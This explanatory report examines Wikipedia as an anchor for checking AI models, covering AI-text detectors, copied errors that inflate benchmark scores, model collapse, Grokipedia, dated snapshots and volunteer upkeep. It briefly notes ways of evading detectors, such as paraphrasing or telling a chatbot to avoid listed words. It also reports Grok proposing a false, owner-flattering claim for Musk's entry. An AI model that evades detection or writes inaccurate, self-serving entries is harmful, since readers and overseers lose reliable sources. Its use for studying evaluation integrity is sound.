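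The study does not measure Wikipedia separately. Wikimedia's sites belong to the most central group, but so do about 900 others, including WordPress.org and the website builder Wix, which have very different rules about who can publish what. The 11.6% is an average over all of them and could be far from the figure for Wikipedia. It also counts every page in the archive, old and new, so it is not comparable with Lebleu's figures for new articles and drafts.

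### What detectors miss

Detectors are much weaker outside English. In tests by Visokay and colleagues, the free version of Pangram caught 36.3% of machine-written texts in other languages, Binoculars caught 15.1%, and Pangram 4 caught 70.8%. These results cover only a few languages, including Chinese, German, Russian and Italian but not French, Spanish or Japanese. Over half of the non-English web pages were in languages absent from all of the researchers' test collections.

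If a detector catches 36.3% of machine-written text and never flags human-written text, a flagged share of 5% means the real share is about 14%. For a language with little digital text, such as Greenlandic, nobody knows what fraction of machine-written text the detector catches, so this correction is impossible, and a low flagged share might mean only that the detector doesn't work.

Detectors can also fail when somebody paraphrases a chatbot's text or changes its spacing and markup. The public list of signs may help people avoid detection too, since anyone can ask a chatbot not to use the listed words. For this reason, the advice page asks editors not to remove the signs without fixing the text's real problems. An editor who removes "tapestry" from an article but doesn't correct its references gives the next reader less reason to check them.

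The Wikimedia Foundation is developing a tool called Paste Check to detect text pasted directly from certain chatbots. It should help with newcomers who don't know the rules, but someone who wants to hide the source could probably get around it. Anthropic's chatbot Claude sometimes refuses to write a Wikipedia article, citing the encyclopedia's rules. If every large provider's chatbot did this, fewer inexperienced people would add chatbot text. Others could still use models that anyone can download and modify.

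The miss rate is the hardest error rate to measure. Researchers can estimate false positives from the billions of pages that people wrote before 2022, but they have no comparable collection of Wikipedia articles known to have been written by current models, so they have to rely on benchmarks, which disagree. Across the English collections that Visokay and colleagues used, the free version of Pangram caught between 66% and 100% of the texts that involved AI. If a detector with that range and no false positives flagged 20% of texts, the real share involving AI would be between 20% and 30%.

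### False accusations

Even a good detector flags some human writing as machine-written. In the example with 10,000 texts, between 80 and 95 people would have to defend work they wrote themselves. Wikipedia's Signs of AI writing warns that false accusations can drive away new editors and create an atmosphere of suspicion.

Being flagged by a detector can have serious consequences outside Wikipedia too. In October 2026, a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of the story that had just won the Caine Prize for African Writing. The organisers put the story under review. The author denied using AI, and the dispute was unresolved when Visokay and colleagues described the case. A detector can't settle such a dispute, because its score measures only how closely the wording resembles other texts.

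False positives may also become more common. Studies have found that people's speech and writing are picking up habits from language models. Pangram has an excellent record on text written before ChatGPT, but it may do less well with people who have spent three years reading chatbot answers and now write a little like them.

Several flags on the same person's work are stronger evidence than one, but a detector's mistakes on that work probably aren't independent. If something in the person's natural style resembles a chatbot's, the detector is likely to flag all their articles for the same reason. The chance that it wrongly flags five human-written articles by one person is therefore probably higher than the one in ten billion that a 1% error rate would give if the mistakes were independent. Comparing the articles with what the person wrote before ChatGPT would be a better test than running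 the detector again.

### What a flag justifies

A flag is a good reason to read a text's sources. If they don't support the text, an editor can remove it under the ordinary rules without proving who wrote it. A flag also justifies asking the author how they wrote the text and looking at their other recent edits. The advice page suggests giving people a chance to explain a reference that seems invented. Someone who can supply the right link, or quote the relevant passage from a real source, probably made an ordinary mistake.

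Wikipedia's rules require more evidence than a flag to punish anyone or to use speedy deletion. 林 points out that no score, however high, is enough on its own for speedy deletion.

The standard can be lower for a developer choosing Wikipedia articles to test a model against, because leaving out a good article harms nobody's reputation. In the earlier example, where 2,000 of 10,000 texts are machine-written, dropping every flagged text would remove 1,600 of those and 80 human-written ones. Of the 8,320 texts left, 400 would still be machine-written, so the share would fall from 20% to just under 5%. Those 400 would be the ones the detector finds hardest to recognise, and running it again would not remove them.

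## Independence: when a reference work repeats the models it is used to check

Suppose a detector removes most of the machine-written articles from a developer's test set but misses some. The ones it misses do the most damage if the model under test wrote them, because that model's mistakes then count as correct answers. An anchor is *independent* of a model if none of the anchor's errors come from that model. This depends only on where the errors come from, not on how many there are.

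### How copying improves a model's score

In this invented example, a model makes 1,000 claims, 100 of them wrong, and a reference work has an entry on each claim. People researched 850 of the entries and got them all right. They copied the other 150 from the model, including 15 of its mistakes.

| | Claims | Model's errors | Errors the check finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries people researched | 850 | 85 | 85 |
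| Entries copied from the model | 150 | 15 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 85 |

The measured error rate is 8.5%, although the model gets 10% of its claims wrong. If *e* is the true error rate and *c* is the share of entries copied from the model, the measured rate is *e* × (1 − *c*), as long as the model is wrong equally often on copied subjects and on the rest. But people may rely on a chatbot more for obscure subjects, where it makes more mistakes. If 45 of the model's 100 errors were in the copied entries, the measured rate would fall to 5.5%.

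Random errors in an anchor usually make a model look worse. Suppose nobody copied anything, but 5% of the entries are wrong for unrelated reasons, such as typing errors. Then 45 of the model's 900 correct claims conflict with a wrong entry. Its 100 wrong claims still count as wrong unless an entry happens to contain the same mistake, so the measured error rate rises from 10% to about 14.5%. The main exception is a model that learned the work's mistakes in training and gets credit for repeating them.

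Copying can also rank the worse model first. Suppose a rival errs on 9% of claims, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first model's. In the example with 150 copied entries, the rival is marked wrong for its own mistakes and for disagreeing with the 15 wrong entries. Its measured error rate is about 10.4%, compared with 8.5% for the worse model. Random errors in the reference work would have raised both models' measured rates by about the same amount.

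If a developer rewards the model for claims that the reference work supports, training reinforces the 15 copied mistakes. The test accepts these mistakes, so people can find them only by checking some of the accepted claims against evidence from outside the work.

### How a model's text gets into the anchor

A reference work repeats a model most directly when somebody pastes chatbot text into an article. A detector may flag such text without identifying which model wrote it. Text from a different model is safer than text from the one under test, but the two models may still share mistakes because developers train them on much of the same material.

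Model text can also reach Wikipedia through the sources that editors cite. Visokay and colleagues cite Russell and colleagues' audit of 186,000 articles published by 1,500 American newspapers in summer 2025. About 9% showed signs of AI use, mostly in small local papers. A local paper may be the only source on a town's mayor or a closed factory. If its reporter took a wrong date from a chatbot, an editor can cite the article in good faith, and the date will pass every check against its footnote.

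Scholars use language models too. Kobak and colleagues (2025) looked for sudden rises in the use of certain words across more than 15 million biomedical abstracts, and estimated that authors had used a language model on at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts. Much of this may be harmless, since a researcher who has a chatbot polish a paragraph still supplies the findings. The danger is greater when the model supplies facts or references. The fact-checking site PolitiFact describes a US government health report from May 2025 that cited sources that did not exist, and treats the false citations as an AI-related problem.

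Wikipedia editors can lower a publication's reliability rating once they know it prints unreliable AI text, as they did with CNET, but they can't do this for the many outlets where one reporter in ten uses a chatbot without disclosing it.

### Circular sourcing

The third route is *circular sourcing*, in which a claim appears independently confirmed because a reference work cites a source that took the claim from that same work. In July 2008 an American student, Dylan Breves, added a made-up nickname, "Brazilian aardvark", to Wikipedia's article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon. Eric Randall reported in *The New Yorker* in 2014 that hundreds of websites, several British newspapers and a university press book later used the name. Wikipedia's article later cited one of the newspapers as evidence for it.

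An editor who opened that footnote would have found the name there, so the claim was cited and verified. Only the dates revealed a problem, because Wikipedia's edit history shows that the name appeared in the article before the newspaper story was published. The story therefore can't count as confirmation until somebody finds out where the journalist got the name, although the later date doesn't prove that the journalist copied Wikipedia. By then the joke had also become partly true, since some people did call coatis Brazilian aardvarks.

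Language models have helped keep the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", which doesn't describe a real technique, circulating in scientific papers. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025) traced it to papers from the 1950s in which scanning software had joined words from neighbouring columns. It later appeared in papers by Iranian researchers, probably because the Persian words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot. GPT-3 and later models tended to produce the phrase when asked to continue a suitable passage, while older models did not. By 2025 it had appeared in about twenty papers. Some authors may have got it from a bad translation and others from a chatbot that had learned it from earlier papers, and the printed text doesn't show which.

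This differs from the coati case because no paper had to cite another for the phrase to spread. It also shows why models make circular sourcing harder to detect. If a journalist copied from Wikipedia in 2010, anyone can still read the old version of the page. If a journalist asks a chatbot today, the answer may rest on a Wikipedia sentence the model learned two years ago, without either the answer or the news story citing Wikipedia. An editor can still compare the dates of the Wikipedia edit and the story, but can no longer trace how the claim got from one to the other.

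### Model collapse

A reference work loses its independence if it copies even once from the models it is used to check. *Model collapse*, the loss of accuracy and variety in models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models, takes longer.

The simplest version uses a bell curve in place of a language model. Draw *n* numbers from the curve, calculate their mean and variance (the average squared distance from the mean), and use these to define a new curve. Then draw *n* numbers from the new curve and repeat. A sample clusters slightly more tightly around its own mean than around the true one, so on average each round multiplies the variance by 1 − 1/*n*. If the original variance is *σ*², then after *t* rounds

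expected variance = *σ*² × (1 − 1/*n*)^*t*

With 100 numbers per round, 37% of the variance remains after 100 rounds and less than 1% after 500. The mean also shifts, because each round starts from the previous round's slightly wrong estimate. After 100 rounds it is typically about 0.8 standard deviations from where it began. The curve therefore ends up too narrow and in the wrong place, even though no single round made a large error.

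Rare items disappear first. If one text in a hundred mentions a fact, there is a 37% chance that none of the next 100 texts will. If none do, a model that only reproduces the frequencies it has seen will never mention the fact again. In an encyclopedia, the rare items would be obscure people, small places and minority views.

Adding a few numbers from the original curve in each round changes the result. For samples of 100, the same calculation gives:

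| Numbers drawn from the original curve each round | Expected variance after very many rounds, as a share of the original |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 66% |
| 10 | 95% |
| 50 | 99% |

The best-known experiment is in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024). Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a replacement for that text, trained the next model on the replacement, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a passage that began with medieval architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), a survey of the field, the main finding was that rare events disappeared and the models' output became less varied. When Shumailov and colleagues kept 10% of the original text in each round, the models got only slightly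 worse.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, that developers don't normally throw away their old data. They compared replacing the data in each round with adding the new text to everything collected before. In a simple statistical model, replacement makes the error grow in proportion to the number of rounds, so ten rounds produce ten times the error of one. With accumulation, round *i* adds only 1/*i*² as much error as the first, because each round's new data make up a smaller share of the total. After ten rounds the error is about 1.55 times that of one round, and it never reaches 1.65 times, however many rounds follow. Their experiments with language and image models showed the same contrast.

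### How much human or verified data is enough?

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports general agreement in later work that training only on model output leads to collapse and that keeping real data limits it. There is no agreement yet on how much real data is enough. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) proves that repeated training stays within a bounded distance of a stable state if the ratio of human to synthetic data is above a threshold. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) finds that even 1% real data qualitatively changes the outcome, which fits the bell-curve table.

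*The Deterministic Horizon* also estimates how fast things go wrong without any real data. It measures how far the model has moved from the original on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common), and shows that after *T* generations the expected distance is at least

1 − exp(−*T*² × *d* ÷ (128*π* × *n*))

where *d* is roughly the number of independent features in the data and *n* the size of the smallest sample. If *n* is 100 times *d*, the minimum is only 0.25% after ten generations but 22% after 100. The damage speeds up because each generation's errors also affect the size of the next generation's.

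A proof by Dohmatob and colleagues, reported in *Context Collapse*, looks much more alarming. It shows that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training data grows. This doesn't contradict the finding about 1% real data, which concerns whether a model keeps getting worse from round to round. The proof uses a stricter standard, whether the model does as well as it would have with only human data. A model can meet the looser standard and still be permanently worse than it could have been. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) also uses the stricter standard, defining collapse as doing much worse than the model would with the same amount of natural data.

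All these thresholds come from simplified models, so developers can't use any of them as a target percentage when training on the web. According to Visokay and colleagues, about three-quarters of web pages still contained no machine-written text in August 2026. That is far from the complete replacement that led to collapse in the early experiments, though the machine-written share is growing.

Checking synthetic data can partly make up for a shortage of human data. Feng and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Model Collapse* that filtering generated data through a verifier could prevent collapse in tasks such as summarizing news, even if the verifier made mistakes. For factual text, a reference work is an obvious basis for such a filter. But if the work copied its entries from the model, the filter will pass the errors it should remove. Filtering data therefore requires a reference work that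 is independent of the model, just as scoring a test does.

### Grokipedia: an encyclopedia written by a model

Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia on October 27, 2025, with 885,279 articles. xAI's language model, Grok, writes and edits the articles. Readers can only suggest corrections, which Grok accepts or rejects. By August 2026 the site listed over six million articles.

Musk's case for Grokipedia starts with the complaint that Wikipedia is politically biased. He promised "the truth, the whole truth and nothing but the truth", and Engadget's *X's Grokipedia is online after it briefly crashed out* quotes him calling the project "a necessary step" towards xAI's goal of understanding the universe. *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (Adair, 2026) reports Musk as saying that programmers had told Grok to go through Wikipedia's million most popular articles and add,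 change and delete material. He expected the result to be more complete and balanced, and to use images and video better. A model can also read far more than volunteers have time for and act on a correction at once. In Grokipedia's first months, half of all suggested edits got a decision within about three minutes.

Grokipedia can't be independent of Grok, because Grok writes it. If a developer used Grokipedia to test the version of Grok that wrote it, the copied share in the first example would be close to 100% and the measured error rate close to zero. The "Fact-checked by Grok" label on its articles has the same weakness, because Grok is likely to make the same mistakes when checking an article as when writing it.

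Grokipedia isn't independent of Wikipedia either. *What did Elon change?* reports that 56% of Grokipedia's articles at launch carried a notice that they were adapted from Wikipedia. Some articles without the notice also copied whole passages. For example, both encyclopedias describe the Mejia Thermal Power Station in India as "Commissioned on 1996", with the same grammatical mistake, but Grokipedia's version didn't credit Wikipedia. Only about one in 100,000 of Grokipedia's citations was to a Wikimedia site. Someone who looked up the power station in both works could easily mistake them for independent sources.

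Grokipedia copied Wikipedia unevenly. *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?* (Yasseri and Mohammadi, 2025) compared 17,790 pairs of articles on heavily edited subjects and found that Grokipedia's fell into two groups, one close to Wikipedia and one very different. Newer versions of Grokipedia seem to rely less on Wikipedia's wording, and therefore more on Grok.

### Grokipedia's sources

*What did Elon change?* compared the two works' citations at launch:

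| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to generally reliable sources | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to generally unreliable sources | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Articles citing at least one blacklisted source | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| Citations to sites that outside raters score 0.6 or higher out of 1 | 27.4% | 21.3% |

The first three rows use ratings by Wikipedia's own editors, which favours Wikipedia. One of the paper's two authors also works part-time for Wikimedia Enterprise, the Foundation's commercial service. But the last row uses outside ratings and shows the same pattern. Grokipedia also cited about twice as many sources per article, so it had more chances to include a bad one. Its 42 citations to the neo-Nazi site Stormfront are a tiny share of its total, though Wikipedia had none.

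A low-quality source can do harm in a biography. DiResta, who studies online manipulation, found that her original Grokipedia entry falsely said her Stanford team had censored 22 million tweets during the 2020 election. The claim came from a man she describes as a crank.

Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert (2025) report more recent data in an October 2026 version of *Epistemic Substitution*. They collected 1,000 pairs of heavily edited articles in September 2026 and sorted nearly 600,000 citations by type. Grokipedia cited proportionally less scholarship and journalism than Wikipedia, and more user-generated content and publications by think tanks and campaign groups. *What did Elon change?* had found the opposite for scholarship, with 19 academic sites among Grokipedia's 100 most-cited and only two among Wikipedia's. The two studies covered different articles almost a year apart and counted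 sources differently. A journal article found through Google Books or a news site's video on YouTube counts as scholarship or journalism only if researchers classify the work rather than the website. Mehdizadeh and colleagues stress that a source's type doesn't measure its quality or show whether it supports the claim.

### Grokipedia's accuracy

Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, checked Grokipedia's articles on 1,000 subjects that Wikipedia's editors had revised most often. A language model picked up to ten claims from each article, and the same model compared them with Wikipedia. It then compared them with a set of 133 vetted websites that excluded Wikipedia and its copies. Saeed and Razniewski did the same with articles that GPT-5 mini had written from memory, without looking anything up:

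| | Grokipedia | GPT-5 mini from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by Wikipedia | 79.1% | 86.0% |
| Contradicted by Wikipedia | 1.8% | 0.8% |
| Neither | 19.1% | 13.3% |
| Supported by the vetted websites | 73.4% | 76.3% |
| Contradicted by the vetted websites | 1.7% | 0.7% |

On these figures, outright errors are rare in both, and Grokipedia has more than twice as many. Both rates may be too high, because the judge marked 33 of 99 sampled claims as contradicted by Wikipedia, while the human reviewer marked only 24. The claims that Wikipedia neither supports nor contradicts could be inventions or true details that Wikipedia lacks. Grokipedia's articles could contain more of both because they averaged 7,376 words, compared with about 2,000 for GPT-5 mini's.

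The comparison with Wikipedia also has an independence problem. GPT-5 mini almost certainly learned from Wikipedia, so some of its 86% may come from repeating what it learned there. Its lead over Grokipedia shrinks from about seven points to three on the vetted websites, which is consistent with this. Saeed and Razniewski did not score Wikipedia's own articles, so their test can't show whether Wikipedia is more accurate than Grokipedia.

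Bill Adair, who founded PolitiFact, checked the Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles about himself, a subject he could check without a reference work. He found 32 errors in Grokipedia's article and none in Wikipedia's. Grokipedia's article was eight times as long, so it had about four errors per stretch of text the length of Wikipedia's. Only seven of the 32 errors seemed to be entirely invented. A separate Grokipedia entry merged him with a baseball player of the same name and credited him with managing the Chicago White Sox. He also found that Wikipedia's article dwelt on trivial events and included no criticism of his work. He thinks Grokipedia shows that AI is good at finding details in little-known parts of the web, and that Wikipedia's editors could learn from this.

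PolitiFact reviewed parts of Grokipedia that differ from Wikipedia. The new material often had no citation, had one that didn't support it, or was misleading or opinionated. If that pattern is general, Grokipedia was most reliable where it stayed closest to Wikipedia.

### The 2026 freeze

Grokipedia stopped changing on April 24, 2026, without announcement. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, noticed that some suggested edits had been waiting for more than six weeks. To test whether Grok was avoiding sensitive topics, they suggested adding that SpaceX had sold shares to the public in June, and again got no response. They examined 34,519 pages with suggested edits and found about 13,000 suggestions waiting and no decision dated after late April. Archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after April 24 showed no changes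 to the text.

They also found that the public record of edits had become unreliable. After a mass rewrite in March, many suggestions that Grok had accepted appeared as "rejected", even where the articles contained the change. Wikipedia's defences depend on records that let outsiders see when an error was added and who added it. For Grokipedia, outsiders had to work this out from copies that other organisations had saved.

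Before the freeze, Grok's automated systems had made 57.8% of all edit requests. One of its suggestions shows the risk of leaving both jobs to the model. On January 31, 2026, a day after the release of new files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, Grok proposed adding to Musk's entry that the files had never mentioned him. The Columbia Journalism Review reported that the new files mentioned him several times.

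Updates resumed in late September 2026, and Adair's review that November still found many articles out of date.

### Chatbots that cite Grokipedia

An error in Grokipedia matters more if other models repeat it. The marketing software company Ahrefs sent ChatGPT 13.6 million prompts, and Storyboard18 reports that Grokipedia appeared in more than 263,000 of the answers, or about 2%. The same answers cited the English Wikipedia about 2.9 million times. Another firm, Profound, estimated that Grokipedia made up only 0.01% to 0.02% of ChatGPT's daily citations. An answer can contain several citations, which explains part of the gap, but the choice of prompts probably matters too.

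In March 2026, Ahrefs' *Wikipedia vs Grokipedia* counted about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia across several AI products, mostly ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode, and 24.9 million of Wikipedia. These counts may be out of date. The marketing agency Stan Ventures suggests that ChatGPT had largely stopped citing Grokipedia by March, when the site also lost many of its top positions in Google's results.

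Even a few such citations weaken a common safeguard. People who don't trust a chatbot's memory can ask it for a source, and a link to an encyclopedia looks like one. If the link leads to Grokipedia, one model's output is being used to support another's, and the text may be an uncredited copy of a Wikipedia article that somebody has since corrected. An overseer who finds the same claim in ChatGPT, Grokipedia and Wikipedia may therefore have only one independent source for it.

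Grokipedia also seems to influence Wikipedia. Mehdizadeh and colleagues describe a study by Leung and Strumpf of 1.4 million Wikipedia biographies. Those with a counterpart on Grokipedia later got more readers and more human edits, and editing increased more where the two articles differed more. Wikipedia benefits if editors notice a missing fact on Grokipedia and look for a good source. But if they copy the fact along with Grokipedia's footnote, a claim that Grok generated enters the encyclopedia that other developers use to check their models.

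## Versions: live pages, dated copies and frozen archives

An AI system always works from a particular version of Wikipedia. A chatbot with a search tool may fetch the current version of an article. Developers who train models usually download a *snapshot*, a copy of the whole corpus as it stood on a given date. Others choose an old one, for example to get text written before chatbots.

Suppose in September 2026 an editor corrects the year of Ida Korsund's textbook from 1938 to 1936. A chatbot that fetches the article the next day gets the right year. A test based on the August snapshot still marks 1936 as an error, and a test based on a 2022 archive always will. If the edit had been vandalism, the older copies would have been more accurate.

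### What Wikimedia publishes

The Wikimedia Foundation offers free copies of all its public wikis, with the current text of every page in one set of files and the full edit history in another. It used to add a partial update in the middle of each month, but stopped in January 2026. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026) records a complaint that the change broke people's programs without warning, and a developer agreed that the Foundation should have announced it first.

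Anyone can use the history files to rebuild an article as it stood on an earlier date. However, *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation* (Tran, Champion and colleagues, 2022) explains that the files cover only pages that still existed when the Foundation made the files. A copy of the November 2022 Wikipedia rebuilt from a current file therefore lacks the hoax articles that administrators have deleted since, along with any sound articles they deleted, while a file saved at the time still contains them.

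Wikimedia Enterprise, the Foundation's commercial service, supplies pages in the form readers see. According to Wikimedia Enterprise's *Snapshot API*, anyone with an account can download a snapshot of a whole language edition free once a month, and paying customers can get a new one every day. The German snapshot held about 3.2 million articles in September 2026. A snapshot may include a few articles that administrators have already deleted, but later snapshots leave them out. Enterprise also provides the current version of individual articles on request and sells a stream of every change.

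Each article comes with what Wikimedia Enterprise calls credibility signals, including the latest edit's revert-risk score, the editor's experience, the number of people watching the page and any protection against editing. In one of its examples, the latest edit to the article on the 2024 Summer Olympics had an estimated 72% chance of being reverted. But the editor had made 1,632 edits and said this one was an attempt to simplify a table cell, and 527 people were watching the page. A customer who looked only at the score would probably have rejected a harmless edit.

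Wikimedia Enterprise stresses in *What are Credibility Signals* that the signals are not judgements about accuracy. Its *Best Practices* advises customers to combine several signals and test their thresholds before relying on them. Many of the signals describe the latest edit, so they are little help in catching a false sentence added years ago.

### How much damage a snapshot holds

Old damage matters because of how it accumulates. If bad edits arrive at a steady rate and each one damages a different entry, then

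damaged entries at any moment = bad edits per day × average lifetime in days

The same rule applies to a shop. If 20 customers arrive every hour and each stays for half an hour, there are about ten in the shop at a time.

Suppose Wikipedia gets 1,000 bad edits a day, and 99% of them last five minutes while 1% last a year. The average lifetime is 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 525,600 minutes, which is about 5,261 minutes, or 3.65 days, although the median is five minutes.

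| | Last five minutes | Last a year |
|---|---|---|
| Bad edits per day | 990 | 10 |
| Damaged entries at any moment | 3.4 | 3,650 |
| Share of the damage | 0.1% | 99.9% |

The typical repair time is a poor guide to how many damaged entries a snapshot contains. A faster bot that cut that time from five minutes to one would remove fewer than three damaged entries from a typical snapshot, while editors would remove about 1,800 if they found half of the year-long cases on their first day.

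Real lifetimes vary more, but the hoax articles that Kumar and colleagues studied show a similar pattern. Only 4% lasted more than a month after review, including the 1% that lasted more than a year. Even if every other hoax lasted the maximum time for its group, that 4% would make up at least 85% of the hoaxes present at a typical moment. Undetected hoaxes would raise the share further.

A snapshot contains any damage the live site had when the Foundation copied it. Editors keep repairing the live site but can't repair the copy. Researchers have shown that snapshots can preserve even short-lived edits.

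### Waiting before accepting an edit

People who copy Wikipedia can reduce this risk by waiting before they accept each edit. In *Okapi* (2020), RBrounley_WMF, a Foundation employee, proposed publishing five versions of each wiki, from the raw text to a very cautious one. In the cautious version, an edit with a good score from the Foundation's vandalism software would wait six hours, and an unregistered person's edit could wait a day. The least strict filtered version would cut these waits to five minutes and thirty minutes.

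The Foundation's own researchers objected that nobody had tested these numbers. One was confident that a six-hour wait would not work as a rule for every wiki, because the right wait depends on how many people read and watch a page. They also thought it risky for the Foundation to call any text "safe", since the software could recognise slurs but not a wrong release date for a vaccine. They preferred to give customers the separate measurements and let them decide. Enterprise now does something close to this with its signals.

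Waiting also does less than one might expect. A repair is an edit too, so if repairs have to wait as long as everything else, damage that outlasts the wait enters the copy late and leaves it equally late. The copy does better if it accepts a repair at once, for instance when an editor restores a version that the copy had already accepted. In the example with 1,000 bad edits a day:

| Wait before accepting an edit | Damaged entries if repairs wait too | Damaged entries if repairs don't wait |
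|---|---|---|
| None | 3,653 | 3,653 |
| Six hours | 3,650 | 3,648 |
| 30 days | 3,650 | 3,350 |
| Half a year | 3,650 | 1,825 |

Waiting a few hours is still worthwhile, because it keeps out most insults and blanked pages and leaves the copy only slightly out of date. Waiting half a year would halve the damage, but the copy would also lack half a year of good edits.

Another method is to take the last version of an article that stood for a set time, such as 48 hours. If people edit an article several times a day, there may be no recent version that qualifies, and the copy could fall weeks behind during a major news event. A developer can instead apply the rule to individual words. *TokTrack* (2017), a dataset that tracks every word in the English Wikipedia from edit to edit, treats words that survive their first 48 hours as good or at least uncontentious. With such data, a developer could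 keep the settled parts of a busy article and leave out the newest additions.

An edit's survival is good evidence of its accuracy only if somebody has read it. Half of the false claims in Magnus's first experiment were still untouched after 48 hours, and the hoax article on Jar'Edo Wens would have passed any waiting period shorter than nine years. One commenter on the *Okapi* proposal suggested counting how many of the editors who watch a page had recently visited it. An edit that twenty of them have seen and left alone is probably safer than one that has stood for a month on a page nobody opened.

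### Review before publication

Wikipedia can also hide newcomers' edits until somebody approves them. The German edition has done this since 2008 with Flagged Revisions. It automatically exempts registered editors once they have made 300 edits, at least 30 with a comment.

Tran and colleagues found evidence that this spares readers a lot of vandalism. They compared the year before and the year after 17 editions switched the feature on, counting edits that readers could see and that somebody later reverted. For unregistered editors, this number fell by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large drop compared with its usual monthly variation. The feature did little harm to newcomers. Before the change, about 67% of registered newcomers whose first edits never appeared came back to edit again, and the feature lowered this by about 2%. Unregistered people may have edited somewhat less. The quality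 of newcomers' edits didn't clearly improve, so reviewers had about as much bad text to deal with as before.

Delays vary widely between editions. When the study appeared in 2022, the German Wikipedia had 19,994 people with the right to review, and an unregistered person's edit waited a median of two hours. The Russian Wikipedia had 2,422 reviewers and a median wait of more than 13 days. An edition with few reviewers would protect its readers from vandalism but also delay corrections for weeks. The Foundation stopped introducing the feature on more wikis in 2017 because of technical problems and the staff time it needed.

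Reviewers look mainly for vandalism and obvious mistakes, and after 17 years of review before publication, the German Wikipedia still contained many ordinary errors. *How bad (or good) is Wikipedia?* (Smallbones and Kolbe, 2025) describes how the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Sonntagszeitung* examined more than 1,000 random articles. AI software picked out suspicious statements, the newspaper's archive staff checked them, and an article counted as faulty only if two people were convinced. More than a third of the articles had a problem. At least 20% contained outdated information, and almost as many contained something that had never been correct. Some of the newspaper's findings were themselves mistaken, including one about where a Scottish road ends.

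### Archives from before ChatGPT

A snapshot taken before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 contains almost no text written by language models, apart from a few early experiments, so it is independent of current models.

A frozen archive, however, keeps all the mistakes Wikipedia contained when it was saved. Within about two weeks of the German newspaper's report, volunteers had dealt with roughly a quarter of the problems it listed, but an archive from 2022 has none of these corrections. The information in an archive can also be older than the archive itself. The newspaper found that the article on the clothing company Levi Strauss still gave the number of shops from 2009, so that figure was already 13 years old in a 2022 copy.

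In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) studied how outdated answers affect tests of AI models. They took five popular benchmarks from 2017 to 2023, picked out the questions whose answers can change, and automatically looked up the current answers, mostly on Wikipedia. By July 2025, between 24% and 64% of the stored answers to these questions were out of date, depending on the benchmark. One answer key from 2023 still named China as the most populous country, although India had overtaken it. The benchmarks with the highest and lowest shares of outdated answers both came out in 2019, so the kind of question seems to matter at least as much as age. The exact percentages are uncertain because only about 90% of the look-ups that people checked were correct.

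The eight models in the study lost points on 8% to 24% of these questions, depending on the model and the benchmark, because their correct, current answers didn't match an outdated answer key. GPT-4o-mini, one of the more capable models tested, was among the worst affected.

Old text can also mislead a model that reads it. One benchmark supplies a passage with each question. Without the passages, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, matched the current answers more often than the benchmark's outdated answers, by 2.7 percentage points. With the passages, it matched the outdated answers more often, by 12.2 points. A chatbot that looks things up in an old archive could likewise replace a correct answer with an obsolete one.

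### Live retrieval

Fetching the current page avoids the delay but also passes on new damage. Sage Ross, the chief technology officer of Wiki Education, said in September 2026 that chatbots take up new Wikipedia edits quickly, though he didn't say how quickly, and that even obscure articles have become targets for people promoting a person, product or cause. Few editors watch obscure articles, so a chatbot may repeat a promotional sentence long before anyone on Wikipedia notices it.

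Live pages can be out of date too, as were a fifth of the current articles the German newspaper tested. Leonhard Dobusch, a professor who also edits Wikipedia, pointed out that editors usually improve an article quickly when it suddenly attracts wide interest, but the newspaper found that almost 90% of page views go to the 99% of articles that aren't attracting such interest.

### Which version for which use

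For training, a recent snapshot with a delay of a few weeks is usually the best choice. A developer can't correct a finished model by editing an article, and a few weeks make little difference to a model that will be in use for months. Some developers repeat Wikipedia several times in their training text, as the research group EleutherAI did for its collection, the Pile, so any damaged entry is repeated too. Adding an archive from before ChatGPT supplies human-written text, which helps against model collapse. Where the two copies disagree about a fact that has changed, the newer one should take priority.

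Evaluations need a shared, dated snapshot, because two models' scores aren't comparable if the answers changed between tests. For facts that don't change, such as a dead chemist's birthplace, a developer could use only statements that were in Wikipedia before ChatGPT's release and are still there today. A model is unlikely to have written them, and editors have had four more years to correct them. An outdated count of Levi Strauss shops could still pass this filter, so questions about changing facts need to state a date and have an answer that somebody has recently checked.

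For live checking, the checker should start with the current page, since relying on an old copy would lead it to mark true news as false. It can compare the relevant sentence with the version from a week earlier and use the sentence if it hasn't changed. If it has changed, a person or a second program should open the cited source before relying on either version. The checker should also save the page's version number so that anyone who later questions the result can look up the same text.

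## Upkeep: the volunteers, readers and money behind a reference work

Every version of Wikipedia, live or saved, depends on the work volunteers had done up to that point. If volunteers stopped, its articles would slowly become less reliable even without vandalism.

### Why articles get worse without attention

Suppose nobody looks after the article on Ida Korsund, the invented chemist, for ten years. It still says that a museum in Bergen displays her notebooks, but the museum has closed. A university has reorganised its website, so one footnote leads to an error page. The claim it supports may still be true, but readers can't check it there. A visitor has added two paragraphs from a chatbot, and nobody has checked them against their sources.

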